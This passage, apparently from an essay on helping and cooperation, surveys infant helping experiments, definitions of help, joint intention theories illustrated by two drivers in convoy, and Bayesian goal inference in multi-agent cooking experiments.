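If the infant adopted the man's goal in the form "get the marker", she would pick up the marker and keep it. Michael and Székely use this to reject an older theory, *goal contagion*, which holds that observing a goal primes the observer to pursue the same goal for herself. They admit that their own theory predicts too much, because people constantly picture things they could do without doing them. Something must therefore hold most of these impulses back. If so, adults distracted by a second task should help more, because they have less capacity left for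 holding back. They propose this as a test but have not run it.

*Pro-social cognition* (Roessler and Perner, 2015) explains helping in terms of reasons. In its example, Max takes an umbrella because getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella will keep him dry. A child can see that these facts about the world count in favour of taking the umbrella without thinking about what Max believes or desires. They can also be reasons for other people. If it would be bad for Max to get wet and the child is holding the umbrella, she has a reason to give it to him. On this view, the infant sees that it would be good for the man to have his marker and that she is the one who can reach it. She cares about him, but she does not need a theory of his mental states.

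Roessler and Perner distinguish "good for Max" from "good, according to Max". A toddler can understand that rain is bad for Max and good for a frog, since that is a difference between Max and the frog. She has trouble understanding that Max thinks something is good when it isn't, because she then has to represent his view as well as the facts.

Most of the evidence on motives does not distinguish between these explanations. A child who had picked up the man's goal from his movements, through goal slippage, would also help without a reward and in his absence, and would calm down once somebody else had returned the crayon. A better test would have the man lose interest in the marker halfway through. An infant who had adopted his goal for his sake should then stop, as Tom does when Nadia texts that she no longer needs cream. An infant who had acquired the goal through slippage should carry on,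 and might even protest. Roessler and Perner's account predicts that she will stop if she sees that he no longer needs the marker. Michael and Székely derive the prediction about slippage but report no experiment on it.

### Helping someone who is mistaken

Adoption for the man's sake and Roessler and Perner's account make different predictions when the adult is wrong about the facts. In a 2009 experiment by Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, a man put his toy in box A and left the room. An experimenter moved it to box B and locked both boxes, and the man came back and tried to open A. Of 37 children aged about 18 or 30 months, 28 went to B. When the man stayed and watched the move, 30 of another 37 children helped him open A. Buttelmann and colleagues concluded that the children used his belief to work out his goal. If he thought the toy was in A, he was looking for it, but if he had seen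 it moved, he must have wanted to open A for some other reason.

In *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues suspected that the children had worked out the man's goal from what happened earlier. He was still playing with his toy when he left, and somebody then sneaked it into another box, so he would want it when he got back. In their version, they added a box C that had never held the toy. A woman left the room, somebody moved the toy to box B while she was away, and she came back and tried to open C. She had no reason to think the toy was in C, so children who relied on her beliefs should have helped her open it. Of the 24 children who went to either B or C, 18 went to B.

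In *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*, published by Cognition and Culture, the philosopher Pierre Jacob objects that a child who does read beliefs might do the same. Nothing the woman believes explains her attempt on C. The child knows that she wants her toy and that she is wrong about where it is, and may conclude that fetching it would help most. Priewasser and colleagues reply that Jacob must then explain why children would infer her goal from her beliefs in one version and from the earlier scene in the other.

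Their reply is fair, but the result supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. It shows that toddlers can tell what someone wants without considering her belief about the box in front of her. The original experiment therefore does not prove that toddlers attribute false beliefs, though they may still be able to. The data are also messy. When Priewasser and colleagues repeated the original two-box experiment, only 6 of the 14 children whose adult had watched the move helped her with the empty box, and many seemed not to know what she wanted from them.

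Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018), in *The practical other*, find support for the reasons account in a game where players collected beads from a common pile or from a rival. Someone who thinks of goals as simply good or bad should see little point in robbing a rival, because it can't be good for the rival's stack both to grow and to shrink. Children who passed a standard test of understanding false beliefs robbed their rivals two and a half times as often as those who failed it. The account predicts this difference, but children who pass such tests may just be better at games.

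### What counts as help

Psychologists say that the infants in these experiments help, but philosophers have written little about what help is. One exception is Raimo Tuomela, who defined it in a 2000 book. On his definition, one agent helps another reach a goal if the second arrived at the goal on her own, the first intends to contribute to it and does so, and the second accepts the contribution. Tuomela thought these conditions too strong.

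Bottazzi and Troquard, in *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, reject both the intention and the acceptance. In their view help is one-sided, and an attempt triggers it. Agent a successfully helps agent b to bring about p when:

- a brings it about that, if b tries to bring about p, then p is true;
- b does try to bring about p.

They write this in a logic of action, where E_a means "a brings it about that" and A_b means "b tries to bring it about that":

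Help(a, b, p) = E_a(A_b p → p) ∧ A_b p

Whatever an agent brings about is true, so the conditional in the first part is true. Since b tries, p must also be true, so successful help always ends in success. But a need not be the one who produces p. Bottazzi and Troquard take an example from the logician Dag Elgesem, whose one-year-old son was learning to eat with a spoon. Elgesem watched throughout the meal, ready to put the food in the boy's mouth if he missed. On their definition, Elgesem was helping even when the boy managed alone, because he had made sure that any attempt would succeed. The definition doesn't require the boy to notice or accept the help.

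The two definitions differ most sharply when a football striker shoots and the ball bounces off a defender into the net. On Tuomela's definition, the defender did not help, because he did not intend to contribute to a goal against his own side and the striker did not accept anything from him. Bottazzi and Troquard's definition counts this as help because the defender's position ensured that the striker's attempt succeeded.

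People do call this helping, but that stretches the word. Roessler and Perner set aside a "merely causal" sense of helping, in which someone who uses a staircase every day helps to wear down the steps. The defender helps in much the same sense. He has not read anyone's mind or adopted anyone's goal, and the striker cannot count on him to do it again. A definition this wide is useful for working out who affected an outcome, but explaining why infants pick up markers requires a narrower one, in which the helper at least responds to what someone else is trying to do.

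Bottazzi and Troquard come closer to this with *subjective help*, in which the helper acts on a belief that the other is trying to do something. They illustrate it with a television advertisement in which a jogger stretches with his hands against his sports car near a cliff, and a passing driver stops and pushes the car over the edge for him. The jogger was not trying to get rid of his car, so this is not successful help, but the driver's behaviour makes sense only as an attempt to help. Similarly, the man in Warneken and Tomasello's experiment was acting, and may not have been trying to put his magazines away at all. The infants still gave subjective help, because they acted on what they took him to be trying to do. Goal adoption also depends on what the adopter believes the other is trying to do.

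People can also benefit from help with something they have not attempted. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* describes a concept of helping in which the helper's goal is to make another agent better off, whether or not that agent has attempted anything. Experiments on whether 12-month-olds already have this concept were inconclusive.

### Acting for someone's interests

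By the age of three, children sometimes help people in ways those people have not chosen. Bottazzi and Troquard cite a study in which an adult asked for something that did not suit her purpose, but children overrode the request and did what they thought best for her. Suppose she asks for a cracked cup to drink from, and a child brings her a sound one. Bottazzi and Troquard count such cases as help without acceptance, but whether a case fits their own definition depends on how one describes what the woman is attempting. The child helps her if she is trying to have a drink, but not if she is trying to get the cracked cup.

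Castelfranchi (2022), in *A theory of tutelary relationships*, describes a more demanding relation, *tutelage*. A tutor acts for another person's interests, including those she does not recognise or rejects. An interest here is something that would be good for a person, whether or not she wants it. Castelfranchi finds tutelage at every level of social life, from affection between two people to politics and democracy. Tom protected an interest when he brought home sorbet because of a guest's allergy, and he could expect Nadia to agree once she remembered the allergy, but tutelage also covers cases in which she would not agree.

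Suppose Ingrid is seventy-eight and her eyesight is failing, but she still drives to choir practice on winter evenings. Her son Erik hides the car keys to keep her off the road. She has told him that she does not want his protection, so he cannot have adopted this goal from her. He has it because of what he believes is good for her, and she cannot change that belief just by saying no.

The objection from autonomy is that this is Ingrid's life, and Erik is substituting his judgement for hers. In their logic of help, Bottazzi and Troquard describe a driver who speeds up slightly whenever the car beside her tries to move into her lane. She ensures that if the other driver tries to change lanes, he fails. Erik likewise ensures that if Ingrid tries to drive to choir practice, she fails. In this logic, the two actions have the same form and differ only in the reason for them. Ingrid cannot check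 Erik's reason, and people who want to control others often give the same one.

A defender of tutelage can reply that Erik is acting on interests Ingrid really has. She wants to go on living, to see her grandchildren and not to run anybody over, and driving in the dark threatens all of these. When Erik hides the keys, he puts these goals ahead of her singing, as she might do herself if she knew how badly she now sees. The reply is strongest when she is missing a fact or can no longer weigh the facts she has. It is much weaker when she knows the risk and accepts it, because Erik is then overruling how she ranks her own goals. Her love for her grandchildren does not settle how much danger she should accept in order to sing.

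He could tell her what the optician said, which would leave the decision to her, or offer to drive her to practice. If she accepts, he has served both her safety and the goal she was pursuing. If she refuses, he may have misread that goal, and she may have wanted to get there by herself.

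## Two drivers in convoy: joint intentions and shared plans

Tom bought cream for Nadia, and infants fetched a marker for a stranger, but neither was a case of acting together. Coordination isn't enough for acting together either. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by stopping at red lights and keeping to their lanes, but they are not a team. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, contrast them with two drivers in a convoy and ask what the convoy has that ordinary traffic lacks.

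Suppose Ben has just moved house and cannot find his way home after dark. Asha knows the way, so she drives ahead and he follows until he recognises the road. The simplest account of their convoy is that each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and that they mutually believe this, just as Nadia and Tom mutually believed that he intended to fetch the cream. The philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed roughly this account of joint intention in 1988.

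Levesque and colleagues think such a convoy would break up. Asha may realise on the way that she only knows Ben's old address. She can then no longer intend to lead him home, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from turning off and leaving him puzzled at a junction. Even if she is considerate and knows the way, the possibility that either driver could drop out without telling the other causes trouble. When she makes an odd turn, Ben may conclude that she has given up and make other plans. If Ben pulls over with engine trouble, Asha may drive on, thinking he now knows the way. He may even keep driving a failing car because he is afraid she will misread his stopping.

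### The joint persistent goal

Levesque and colleagues start with a single committed agent. She has a *persistent goal* p if she believes that p is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until she believes that it is true or never will be. If she wants p for a reason q, she can also drop p once she believes that q no longer holds.

An obvious way to extend this to a team is to replace belief with mutual belief, so that Asha and Ben both go on wanting p until they mutually believe that it is true, impossible or pointless. But as soon as Asha privately discovers that p is impossible, she stops wanting it, and at that moment they do not yet mutually believe anything of the kind. By this definition they were never committed at all. The repair is to ask for something weaker than wanting p. Asha has p as a *weak goal* with respect to Ben in any of these cases:

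- she does not believe that p is true, and wants it to become true;
- she believes that p is true, and wants the two of them to mutually believe this;
- she believes that p will never be true, and wants the two of them to mutually believe this.

Let p be the state in which Asha has led Ben until he knows his way home, and let q be their reason for wanting it. They have a *joint persistent goal* when all of these hold:

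1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal, and this lasts until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

In symbols, with MB for mutual belief, MG for mutual belief that both want p, WMG for mutual belief that both have p as a weak goal, and □¬p for "p will never be true":

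JPG(p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL [MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)] WMG(p)

It follows that a driver who drops out will want to tell the other. Suppose Asha realises that she only knows the old address:

1. She believes that p will never be true, so she no longer wants it.
2. Ben does not know this, so they do not mutually believe that p is impossible, and nothing has yet brought clause 3 to an end.
3. Asha must therefore still have p as a weak goal.
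4. Since she believes that p is impossible, only the last kind of weak goal fits her.
5. She therefore wants the two of them to mutually believe that the convoy has failed, and goes on wanting this until they do.

Normally she will have to signal or phone him. Likewise, Ben cannot just turn into his street when he recognises it, because he still has the goal of letting Asha know. Levesque and colleagues use this to explain why contracts usually specify something concrete to deliver. A contractor has to finish the work and show the client that it is finished.

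The definition makes it hard to leave the convoy. Asha cannot drop out just because she is bored, unless her boredom bears on q and both drivers come to believe that q no longer holds. Ben has to keep following even when he suspects that Asha is about to call it off. Levesque and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that Ben can count on Asha to tell him if he is wasting petrol, and that a convoy whose members quit at the first doubt would break up when one of them made an odd turn.

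A *joint intention* also requires the partners to mutually believe, throughout the action, that they are doing it together. This is why people say "ready?" before lifting a piano and keep signalling to each other on the stairs. Neither is committed to lifting one end regardless of what the other does, because lifting it alone would be useless.

### When the signal may not get through

Ben recognises his road and flashes his headlights. He cannot be sure that Asha saw, so she should flash back, but then she cannot be sure that he saw her reply. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, after a story about two generals who will win only if they attack together and whose messengers may be captured.

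No number of confirmations can guarantee that the two generals attack together. Suppose some exchange of messages were enough, and take the shortest one. Whoever sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrives, so he will attack either way. The other general must then also attack whether or not he receives it, or the first might attack alone. But then they did not need the last message, so the exchange was not the shortest.

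Levesque and colleagues assume that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually. Without this assumption, their definition implies that Asha and Ben, using an unreliable channel, would never be released from their commitment and would go on wanting to confirm things to each other for ever. Levesque and colleagues suggest using the reason q as an escape clause, for example by giving the commitment an expiry date. This works best if the drivers fix the time in advance. If they agree that the convoy ends at ten whatever happens, and both have reliable clocks, they need no message to be released. The drivers could also pull up side by side and talk.

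People mostly settle for less than certainty. If Asha notices nine flashes out of ten, and her misses are independent, she will notice at least one of two flashes 99% of the time, which is good enough for a convoy, though perhaps not for an attack.

Suspicion damages mutual belief as much as an unreliable communication channel does. If Ben privately suspects that Asha means to leave him behind, they have no joint persistent goal, even if he is wrong. Levesque and colleagues apply this to treaties between hostile states, which therefore depend on each side being able to check what the other is doing. The condition is too demanding if read strictly, because many people work well together despite small doubts about a colleague.

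### Plans that fit together

Michael Bratman, whose work on intentions and plans lies behind the BDI model, has a less demanding account of what he calls *shared cooperative activity*. Salice and Satne (2020), in *Helping Others in Interaction*, set out its conditions with the example of two philosophers writing a paper. Applied to the convoy, they are roughly these:

- Asha and Ben each intend that the two of them drive in convoy.
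- Each intends this to happen partly because of the other's intention, so neither is coercing or tricking the other.
- Each intends it to happen through plans that mesh. Asha may prefer the motorway and Ben the coast road, but they cannot take both.
- They respond to each other as they drive.
- Each is committed to helping and supporting the other.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

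Asha's and Ben's intentions depend on each other, since it makes sense for each to keep intending to drive in convoy only as long as the other does. But either of them can end the shared intention alone. If Asha changes her mind, Ben can drop his own intention without being at fault.

The computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed a third account, *SharedPlans*, to describe collaboration among people and computers. It distinguishes *intending to* do something from *intending that* something be the case. Ben intends *to* follow. Asha cannot intend to do Ben's following for him, but she can intend *that* he succeed, which leads her to look for ways to help and to avoid getting in his way. The partners can start with a partial plan and work out the route as they go. They can also contract out part of the work to someone outside the group.

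Now Ben gets a flat tyre and stops.

| Account | What Asha does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Joint persistent goal | She turns back, and does not assume that he knows the way | He has not signalled, so she still has the goal of leading him home |
| Shared cooperative activity | She helps with the tyre, unless she has changed her mind about the convoy | She intends that they drive in convoy, and he cannot do his part |
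| SharedPlans | She looks for any way to get him moving, such as lending a jack or phoning a garage | She intends that he be able to follow |

All three accounts keep Asha from driving off by mistake. They differ if she is tired and wants to go home. Bratman's account allows her to leave, while the joint persistent goal commits her to the convoy until both drivers mutually believe that it is over. SharedPlans gives the most detail about what helping would involve, which is what a programmer needs.

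### Whose problem is the tyre?

Salice and Satne argue that in Bratman's account, Asha lends Ben her jack to solve her own problem. She intends that they complete the convoy, and they can't do that until his tyre is fixed, so it would be irrational for her to leave it unfixed. She knows that fixing it will benefit Ben, but she need not intend to benefit him. Salice and Satne call this *indirect* help. If she also wants to help Ben for his sake, she needs some further motive, such as liking him.

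Tummolini (2014), in *Making our ends meet*, thinks sharing an intention takes more than this. In his view, partners must adopt each other's goals, so that Asha wants Ben to get home because he wants to, and for as long as he does. To do that, she must be able to represent goals from a third-person point of view as well as read his mind. If she adopted Ben's goal as he holds it, "get home", she would drive to her own house. She has to represent it as "Ben gets home", which describes the same goal whoever thinks it. Tummolini adds that each partner intends to *reason* in this way too. Asha would ask what the leader and the follower should each do, and then do the leader's part.

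The two views differ if the story changes slightly. Ben recognises his road and flashes his lights, Asha flashes back, and a minute later his tyre bursts. Bratman's account no longer gives her a reason to stop, because the convoy is over. If she had adopted Ben's goal of getting home, she would still have one. Most people would probably expect her to stop, but they might expect the same of any decent driver, so the case does not show that goal adoption is part of sharing an intention.

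Experiments with toddlers offer some support for the view that partners want more than the result. *Helping Behavior and Joint Action in Young Children* (Satne and Salice, 2015) discusses games in which a child and an adult had to work together, for example to get a ball out of a tube. Children over 18 months protested when the adult stopped playing, even if they already had the ball. Satne and Salice argue that someone who needed a partner only to get the ball would have had no reason to protest after getting it. But the children may have protested just because they were enjoying the game.

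Mutual adoption alone cannot explain the convoy, however. If Asha wanted the convoy only because Ben did, and he wanted it only because she did, neither would have had a reason to start. At least one of them has to want something independently, and Ben wants to get home.

### The business graduates

In 1990 the philosopher John Searle objected to any attempt to build joint intentions out of personal ones and mutual belief. He imagined business graduates who have learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand and believe that each can best help humanity by pursuing his own selfish interests. In one version, each decides on his own to do this, and they all know that the others have too. In the other, they meet on graduation day and make a pact to help humanity in this way. The graduates then act in exactly the same way in both versions, but Searle thought that only those who made the pact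 have a collective intention. He concluded that "we intend" is a basic state of individual minds, which no combination of "I intend" can produce.

The joint persistent goal can distinguish the two groups without a basic "we intend". Suppose one graduate discovers that selfishness is making most people poorer. Without a pact, he can quietly change his career, but if a pact gave the graduates a joint persistent goal, he also has the goal of letting the others know. So clause 3 holds only for the graduates with the pact, although in both groups the graduates want the same result and know that they all do.

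Bratman's account also excludes the graduates who made no pact, because they need not respond to or support one another. But it has difficulty with those who made one, since they scatter across the world and one may drive another out of business, as the pact more or less requires. Bratman qualifies his conditions for competitive games, in which players' plans mesh only up to a point, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But chess players at least respond to each other's moves. SharedPlans faces a similar problem, since a graduate who intends that his classmates succeed should not be trying to ruin them.

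Searle's example is therefore more of a problem for theories of cooperative *activity* than for the idea that personal attitudes can add up to a joint commitment. The pact consists of what individuals said to and believed about one another, all of which a reductive theory can include.

### What the drivers owe each other

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert makes a different objection. If Asha turns off without a word, Ben will be surprised, but he will also think that she had no right to do it and that he is entitled to rebuke her. Gilbert holds that such obligations come with acting together, and that personal intentions cannot explain them. Asha can change a personal intention whenever she likes without wronging anyone, as she does when she decides against a second coffee. Gilbert instead explains the obligations by a *joint commitment*, which the parties make together and neither can cancel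 alone.

This is a serious problem for the joint persistent goal. The theory predicts that Asha will want to tell Ben, but not that she owes it to him. Worse, clause 3 is about what happens later. If she turns off and does not care whether he finds out, the clause is false, so under the definition they never had a joint persistent goal. Ben could then say that he had been wrong about her, but not that she had broken a commitment.

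Bratman can reply that people who act together have usually made promises or encouraged each other to rely on them, and that ordinary morality explains the obligation. He also accepts that people can share an intention without owing each other anything, as the two philosophers in Salice and Satne's example do when they agree to write their paper.

Carassa and Colombetti, in *Steps to a Naturalistic Account of Human Deontology*, doubt that morality is the source of obligations between people. In their example, Ann knocks at Bob's office door and asks if she may talk to him for a minute, and he tells her to come in. She is now entitled to walk in and talk, whether or not he has a moral reason to listen. They think that people have a separate kind of mental representation for such relations. To regard oneself as obligated is to regard oneself as responsible to someone who has authority over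 whether one does the thing, and beliefs, desires and intentions do not contain that element.

Their account gives Ben grounds for his complaint, but he and Asha may not represent the same obligation. He may think she agreed to lead him to his door, while she thinks she agreed to get him off the motorway. Carassa and Colombetti accept that such mismatches occur, and argue that people evolved ways of keeping their representations aligned, including emotions such as resentment. They also hold that a violation can release the other party, so Ben need not keep looking for Asha after she leaves him.

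Gilbert seems right about the convoy, where Ben is relying on Asha and would be lost without her. But joint action may not always involve obligation. Two strangers on a beach who start building a sandcastle together could each leave without much apology.

### Plans that nobody shares

So far every account has put the joint plan in the partners' minds. Castelfranchi and Conte (1992), in *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems*, object that much of the AI research on cooperation assumed "hypercognitive" agents, which believe everything that follows from their beliefs, know their own minds completely and share nearly all their knowledge with one another. They argue that people often cooperate with much less knowledge and reasoning than this, and describe several ways agents can carry out a joint plan that is not in their minds.

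Two vandals arrive separately at an art gallery to destroy the same picture. A guard stops one of them, and while he is busy with her, the other tears the canvas. Both wanted this result and each did something necessary for it, but neither knew about the other. Castelfranchi and Conte call this *accidental* cooperation and do not regard it as true cooperation. Now suppose that a collector hires both vandals, without telling either about the other, to raise the value of the works she owns by the same painter. Only the collector has a cooperative plan, since each vandal is just doing a job for pay.

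Agents can also carry out a plan that none of them has in mind. Producers want to sell, and customers want goods that work. When customers stop buying shoddy products, producers improve them, and the quality of goods rises, though none of them was aiming at that. Castelfranchi and Conte call this cooperation *functional*, because the unintended effect helps maintain the behaviour that produces it. If Adam Smith were right, Searle's graduates without a pact would be cooperating in much the same way, except that they foresee the benefit.

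A dispatcher could organise a convoy on the collector's model. She sends Asha in a white van to deliver a parcel in Ben's street, and tells Ben to follow the van. If Ben gets a flat tyre, Asha drives on because she does not know that anybody is following her, and only the dispatcher can rescue the plan. Partners who share a plan can deal with surprises that its designer did not foresee and may not notice.

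The criticism is therefore about how much of cooperation the theories cover. Castelfranchi and Conte do not show that a deliberate convoy can do without mutual belief. Their own definition of full intentional cooperation requires it, since the partners must have mutual knowledge that they depend on each other and that both want both actions done.

In *Minds as social institutions*, Castelfranchi (2014) suggests that people may coordinate without knowing each other's private beliefs and goals. Someone who plays a role also takes on the beliefs and goals that go with it, and others respond to those instead of his private ones. Asha can treat Ben as a follower who wants to keep her in sight, even if he is driving out of habit and thinking about his supper. Treating him this way makes coordination easier, but it will mislead her when his private thoughts start to affect his driving.

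Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022) observe in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* that, after four decades, most philosophers still try to explain joint action by some special state of the agents, and still disagree about which state. They suspect that this strategy may be causing the disagreement, and propose starting instead from the notion of a collective goal, without assuming any particular state of mind.

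### Teams of programs

Engineers have found the theories useful despite these disputes. Tambe (1997) borrowed the convoy example to explain why agents in complex, changing settings need more than simultaneous, coordinated actions. His system, STEAM, gave each program in a team a general model of teamwork built from joint intentions, which the programs arranged in a hierarchy much like a partial SharedPlan. A program that privately detected that the team's goal was achieved or impossible could therefore infer that the others needed that information, so programmers did not have to foresee each such situation.

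In his teaching slides on joint commitment, the computer scientist Peter Stone lists the automatic goal of reporting one's status as an overhead. STEAM reduced this overhead by sending a message only when the expected loss from silence was greater than the loss from communicating. Suppose that a phone call would take Ben one minute, and that Asha would waste thirty minutes if she did not know he had found his road. If there is a 10% chance that she missed his flashing lights, silence would waste three minutes on average, so he should call. If he saw her wave in the mirror and puts the chance at 1%, silence would waste about twenty seconds on average, so he doesn't need to call.

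This departs from the original theory, in which Ben keeps wanting mutual belief until he has it. A program that stays silent relies on its estimate of what its partner knows, and if the estimate is wrong, the partner may carry on with a task that is already finished. Engineers have also used joint intention theory for robots that work beside people. Leonardo, a humanoid robot, used gestures and other social cues as well as dialogue to coordinate with a human teammate.

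## Two cooks in one kitchen: inferring a partner's goal from its actions

Ben could flash his headlights at Asha, and Tambe's programs could send each other messages, but partners often have to manage without signals. Suppose Priya and Sam work in a restaurant kitchen that is too noisy for talking. Priya has started on either the onion soup or the salad. Sam wants to help but doesn't know which dish she is making, and he can only watch what she does.

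### From an action to a goal

Sam can use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(action)

P(goal) is his *prior*, the probability he gave the goal before he saw the action. P(action | goal) is how likely Priya would be to act this way if she had that goal. P(action) is how likely the action was across all the goals he is considering, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of those goals add up to 1.

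Sam starts by giving each dish a probability of 0.50. Then Priya takes an onion. He thinks she would do this with a probability of 0.8 if she were making soup and 0.3 if she were making salad, so the probability of soup becomes:

(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.73

If she takes a second onion, and the same two probabilities apply, the probability that she is making soup rises to about 0.88. If she then picks up a lettuce, which he would expect with probability 0.2 if she is making soup and 0.7 if she is making salad, it drops back to about 0.67. Steps that are equally likely for both dishes, such as washing her hands, do not change it.

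To use the rule, Sam needs to know how likely each action is for each goal. One way to find out is simulation, where Sam asks himself what he would do if he were making soup. Programs can use inverse planning. For each possible goal, they plan how to reach it from the current situation and treat actions that fit the plan as likely.

If Sam assumed that Priya never made mistakes, one slip could mislead him for good. Suppose she absent-mindedly picked up a lettuce while making soup. He would give soup a probability of zero, and no number of onions could raise it again. Most models therefore assume *noisy rationality*, which means that people usually choose what serves their goal best, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

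P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(action, goal))

Here Q is the value of the action for reaching the goal, and β measures how reliably the person picks valuable actions. If β is 0, she acts at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always picking the most valuable action.

The formula gives the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 if Priya has to choose between an onion and a lettuce, β is 1, and the onion is worth 1.4 more than the lettuce for soup and 0.85 less for salad. If Sam thought her a more careful cook and set β to 2, the probabilities would be 0.94 and 0.15, and seeing her take one onion would raise his probability of soup to 0.86 instead of 0.73. His conclusion therefore depends on how careful he thinks she is, as well as on what she does.

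### Giving weight to a partner's reward

Sam may know exactly what Priya is making and still not lift a finger. In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues turned an inferred goal into a reason to act by making the helper's reward depend on the partner's:

helper's reward = ρ × (partner's expected reward) − cost of the helper's action

The weight ρ is how much the helper cares about the partner. Suppose handing Priya the stockpot is worth 5 to her, and the effort lowers Sam's own payoff by 1. If ρ is 0.5, he gains 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 and hands it over. If ρ is 0.1, he would lose 0.5, so he leaves it on the shelf. If ρ is negative, he gains when she does badly, so he might hide the pot. He needs to know her goal whether he wants to help or hinder her.

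This comes close to goal adoption in Castelfranchi's sense. If Sam becomes convinced that Priya is making salad, handing her the stockpot loses its value for him. But he adopts her goals only by degree, because he weighs each possible goal by its probability. The weight ρ also leaves out his motive, so a friend and a paid assistant could have the same ρ.

Ullman and colleagues tested whether people recognize helping and hindering in this way. They showed 20 adults short animations of two agents in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of these objects. The large agent might also want to reach an object, or it might want to help or hinder the small agent. It could push the small agent, and in half of the 24 scenarios it could also push a boulder. The researchers stopped each scenario at four points, which gave 96 clips, and asked what the large agent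 wanted. They compared the answers with two models. One inferred goals by Bayes' rule, and the other used ten visual cues, such as how far each agent was from the flower.

Across all the clips, the two models matched people's judgements about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 for the Bayesian model and 0.77 for the cue model. The cue model was slightly better at picking out an agent that wanted the flower or the tree, but much worse at distinguishing helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.44 against the Bayesian model's 0.73. It also generalised poorly: when the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, the correlation was only 0.42. Pushing the small agent towards the flower and removing a boulder look different, but both help because they improve the agent's chances of reaching its goal.

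The Bayesian model also misjudged a scenario in which the large agent pushed the small one a single step towards the flower and then went off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping, but the model did not, because the small agent was nearly there and the large one didn't need to push it. People seem to count a gesture as help even when it hardly changes the outcome. Ullman and colleagues add that people often try to help even when they expect to fail, while an agent in their model helps only if there is some chance of success.

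### Dividing up the jobs

Cooks who share a goal must also avoid doing the same job twice. Several research groups have studied this with kitchens modelled on the video game *Overcooked*, in which players chop, cook and serve food under a time limit.

*Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020) compared two kinds of artificial cook. The plain cook chose jobs by importance and distance, and ignored what its partner was doing. The mind-reading cook used Bayes' rule to infer its partner's current job from the partner's last action. If both were pursuing the same job and the partner was closer, it left that job to the partner and chose another.

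The researchers recruited 111 people: 27 played with the plain cook, 28 played with the mind-reading cook, and 56 played in pairs without talking or gesturing. Everyone played in five kitchens, for 500 time steps in each. A dish was worth 150 points if the team served it at once, and a point less for every step of delay. Teams with the mind-reading cook scored about 122 points more per game than teams with the plain cook, a little less than the value of one dish served at once. Pairs of people scored highest.

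Mind reading also helped when programs played with each other. A team of two plain cooks gained about 27 points when one of them became a mind reader, and another 61 when both did. The benefit was largest in kitchens where the jobs were far apart, so a wasted trip took more time. In two kitchens where each player had an advantage at different jobs, the benefit was smaller than the researchers had expected.

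The experiment shows that this way of avoiding duplicated work is useful, but not how much of the benefit comes from inferring goals, because Lim and colleagues did not test a cook that left every job to whoever was nearest. Their cook also started from equal priors at every step instead of building on its earlier inferences, so after two onions it would still have given soup a probability of 0.73 rather than 0.88.

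In *Too Many Cooks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used the whole history of the cooks' actions. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, assigns a probability to every way of allocating jobs among the cooks. With two cooks and two jobs there are four allocations, two in which each cook takes a different job and two in which both work on the same job. The prior favours allocations that would take less time. After every step, each cook updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks the most likely allocation and does its part. This resembles what Falcone and Castelfranchi call weak delegation, because each cook relies on the others to do jobs that they have not agreed to do.

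Each cook makes these calculations only from what everyone can see, and leaves out what it privately knows about its own intention. It works out its own job as an onlooker would. This helps the cooks arrive at the same allocation, although random differences in their planning can still lead them to different ones.

Wu and colleagues compared the method with four simpler kinds of cook in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table gives the average number of time steps a team needed, with a limit of 100.

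| Kind of cook | How it chooses a job | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | Starts from informed priors and updates them | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Fixed Beliefs | Starts from the same priors and never updates them | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Uniform Priors | Starts from equal priors and updates them | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Divide and Conquer | Updates, but never considers sharing a job | 71.6 | 67.2 |
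| Greedy | Takes the job it can finish fastest and ignores the others | 71.1 | 75.9 |

Cooks using Bayesian Delegation were the fastest, but in teams of two, cooks that never learned from their partners' actions were only about two steps slower. Most of the advantage over cooks that started with equal priors therefore came from a sensible first guess about who should do what. Updating beliefs mattered more with three cooks, and with recipes that could be completed in several orders. For example, a cook holding a plate and another holding lettuce could get stuck waiting for each other to put something down. Cooks that updated their beliefs could end the standoff by giving way.

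The advantage also shrank when the partners used different methods, because a cook that infers goals well can help only so much if its partner ignores it. In an earlier version by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), also called *Too many cooks*, such mixed pairs averaged 48.3 steps with a Bayesian Delegation cook, 48.8 with a Uniform Priors cook and 50.0 with a Fixed Beliefs cook.

In a separate test, 60 people watched six scenes of two cooks and judged what each was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the other four methods, after the researchers set β to fit the human data. One limitation was that cooks sharing a job could not detect when their own part was over. For example, a cook that had passed the lettuce across the counter for its partner to chop did not infer that it could start another task.

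### Keeping a partner's beliefs separate

In all these kitchens, everyone can see everything. Real partners may have different information. If somebody moved the onions while Priya was out, Sam has to keep track of both where they are and where she thinks they are.

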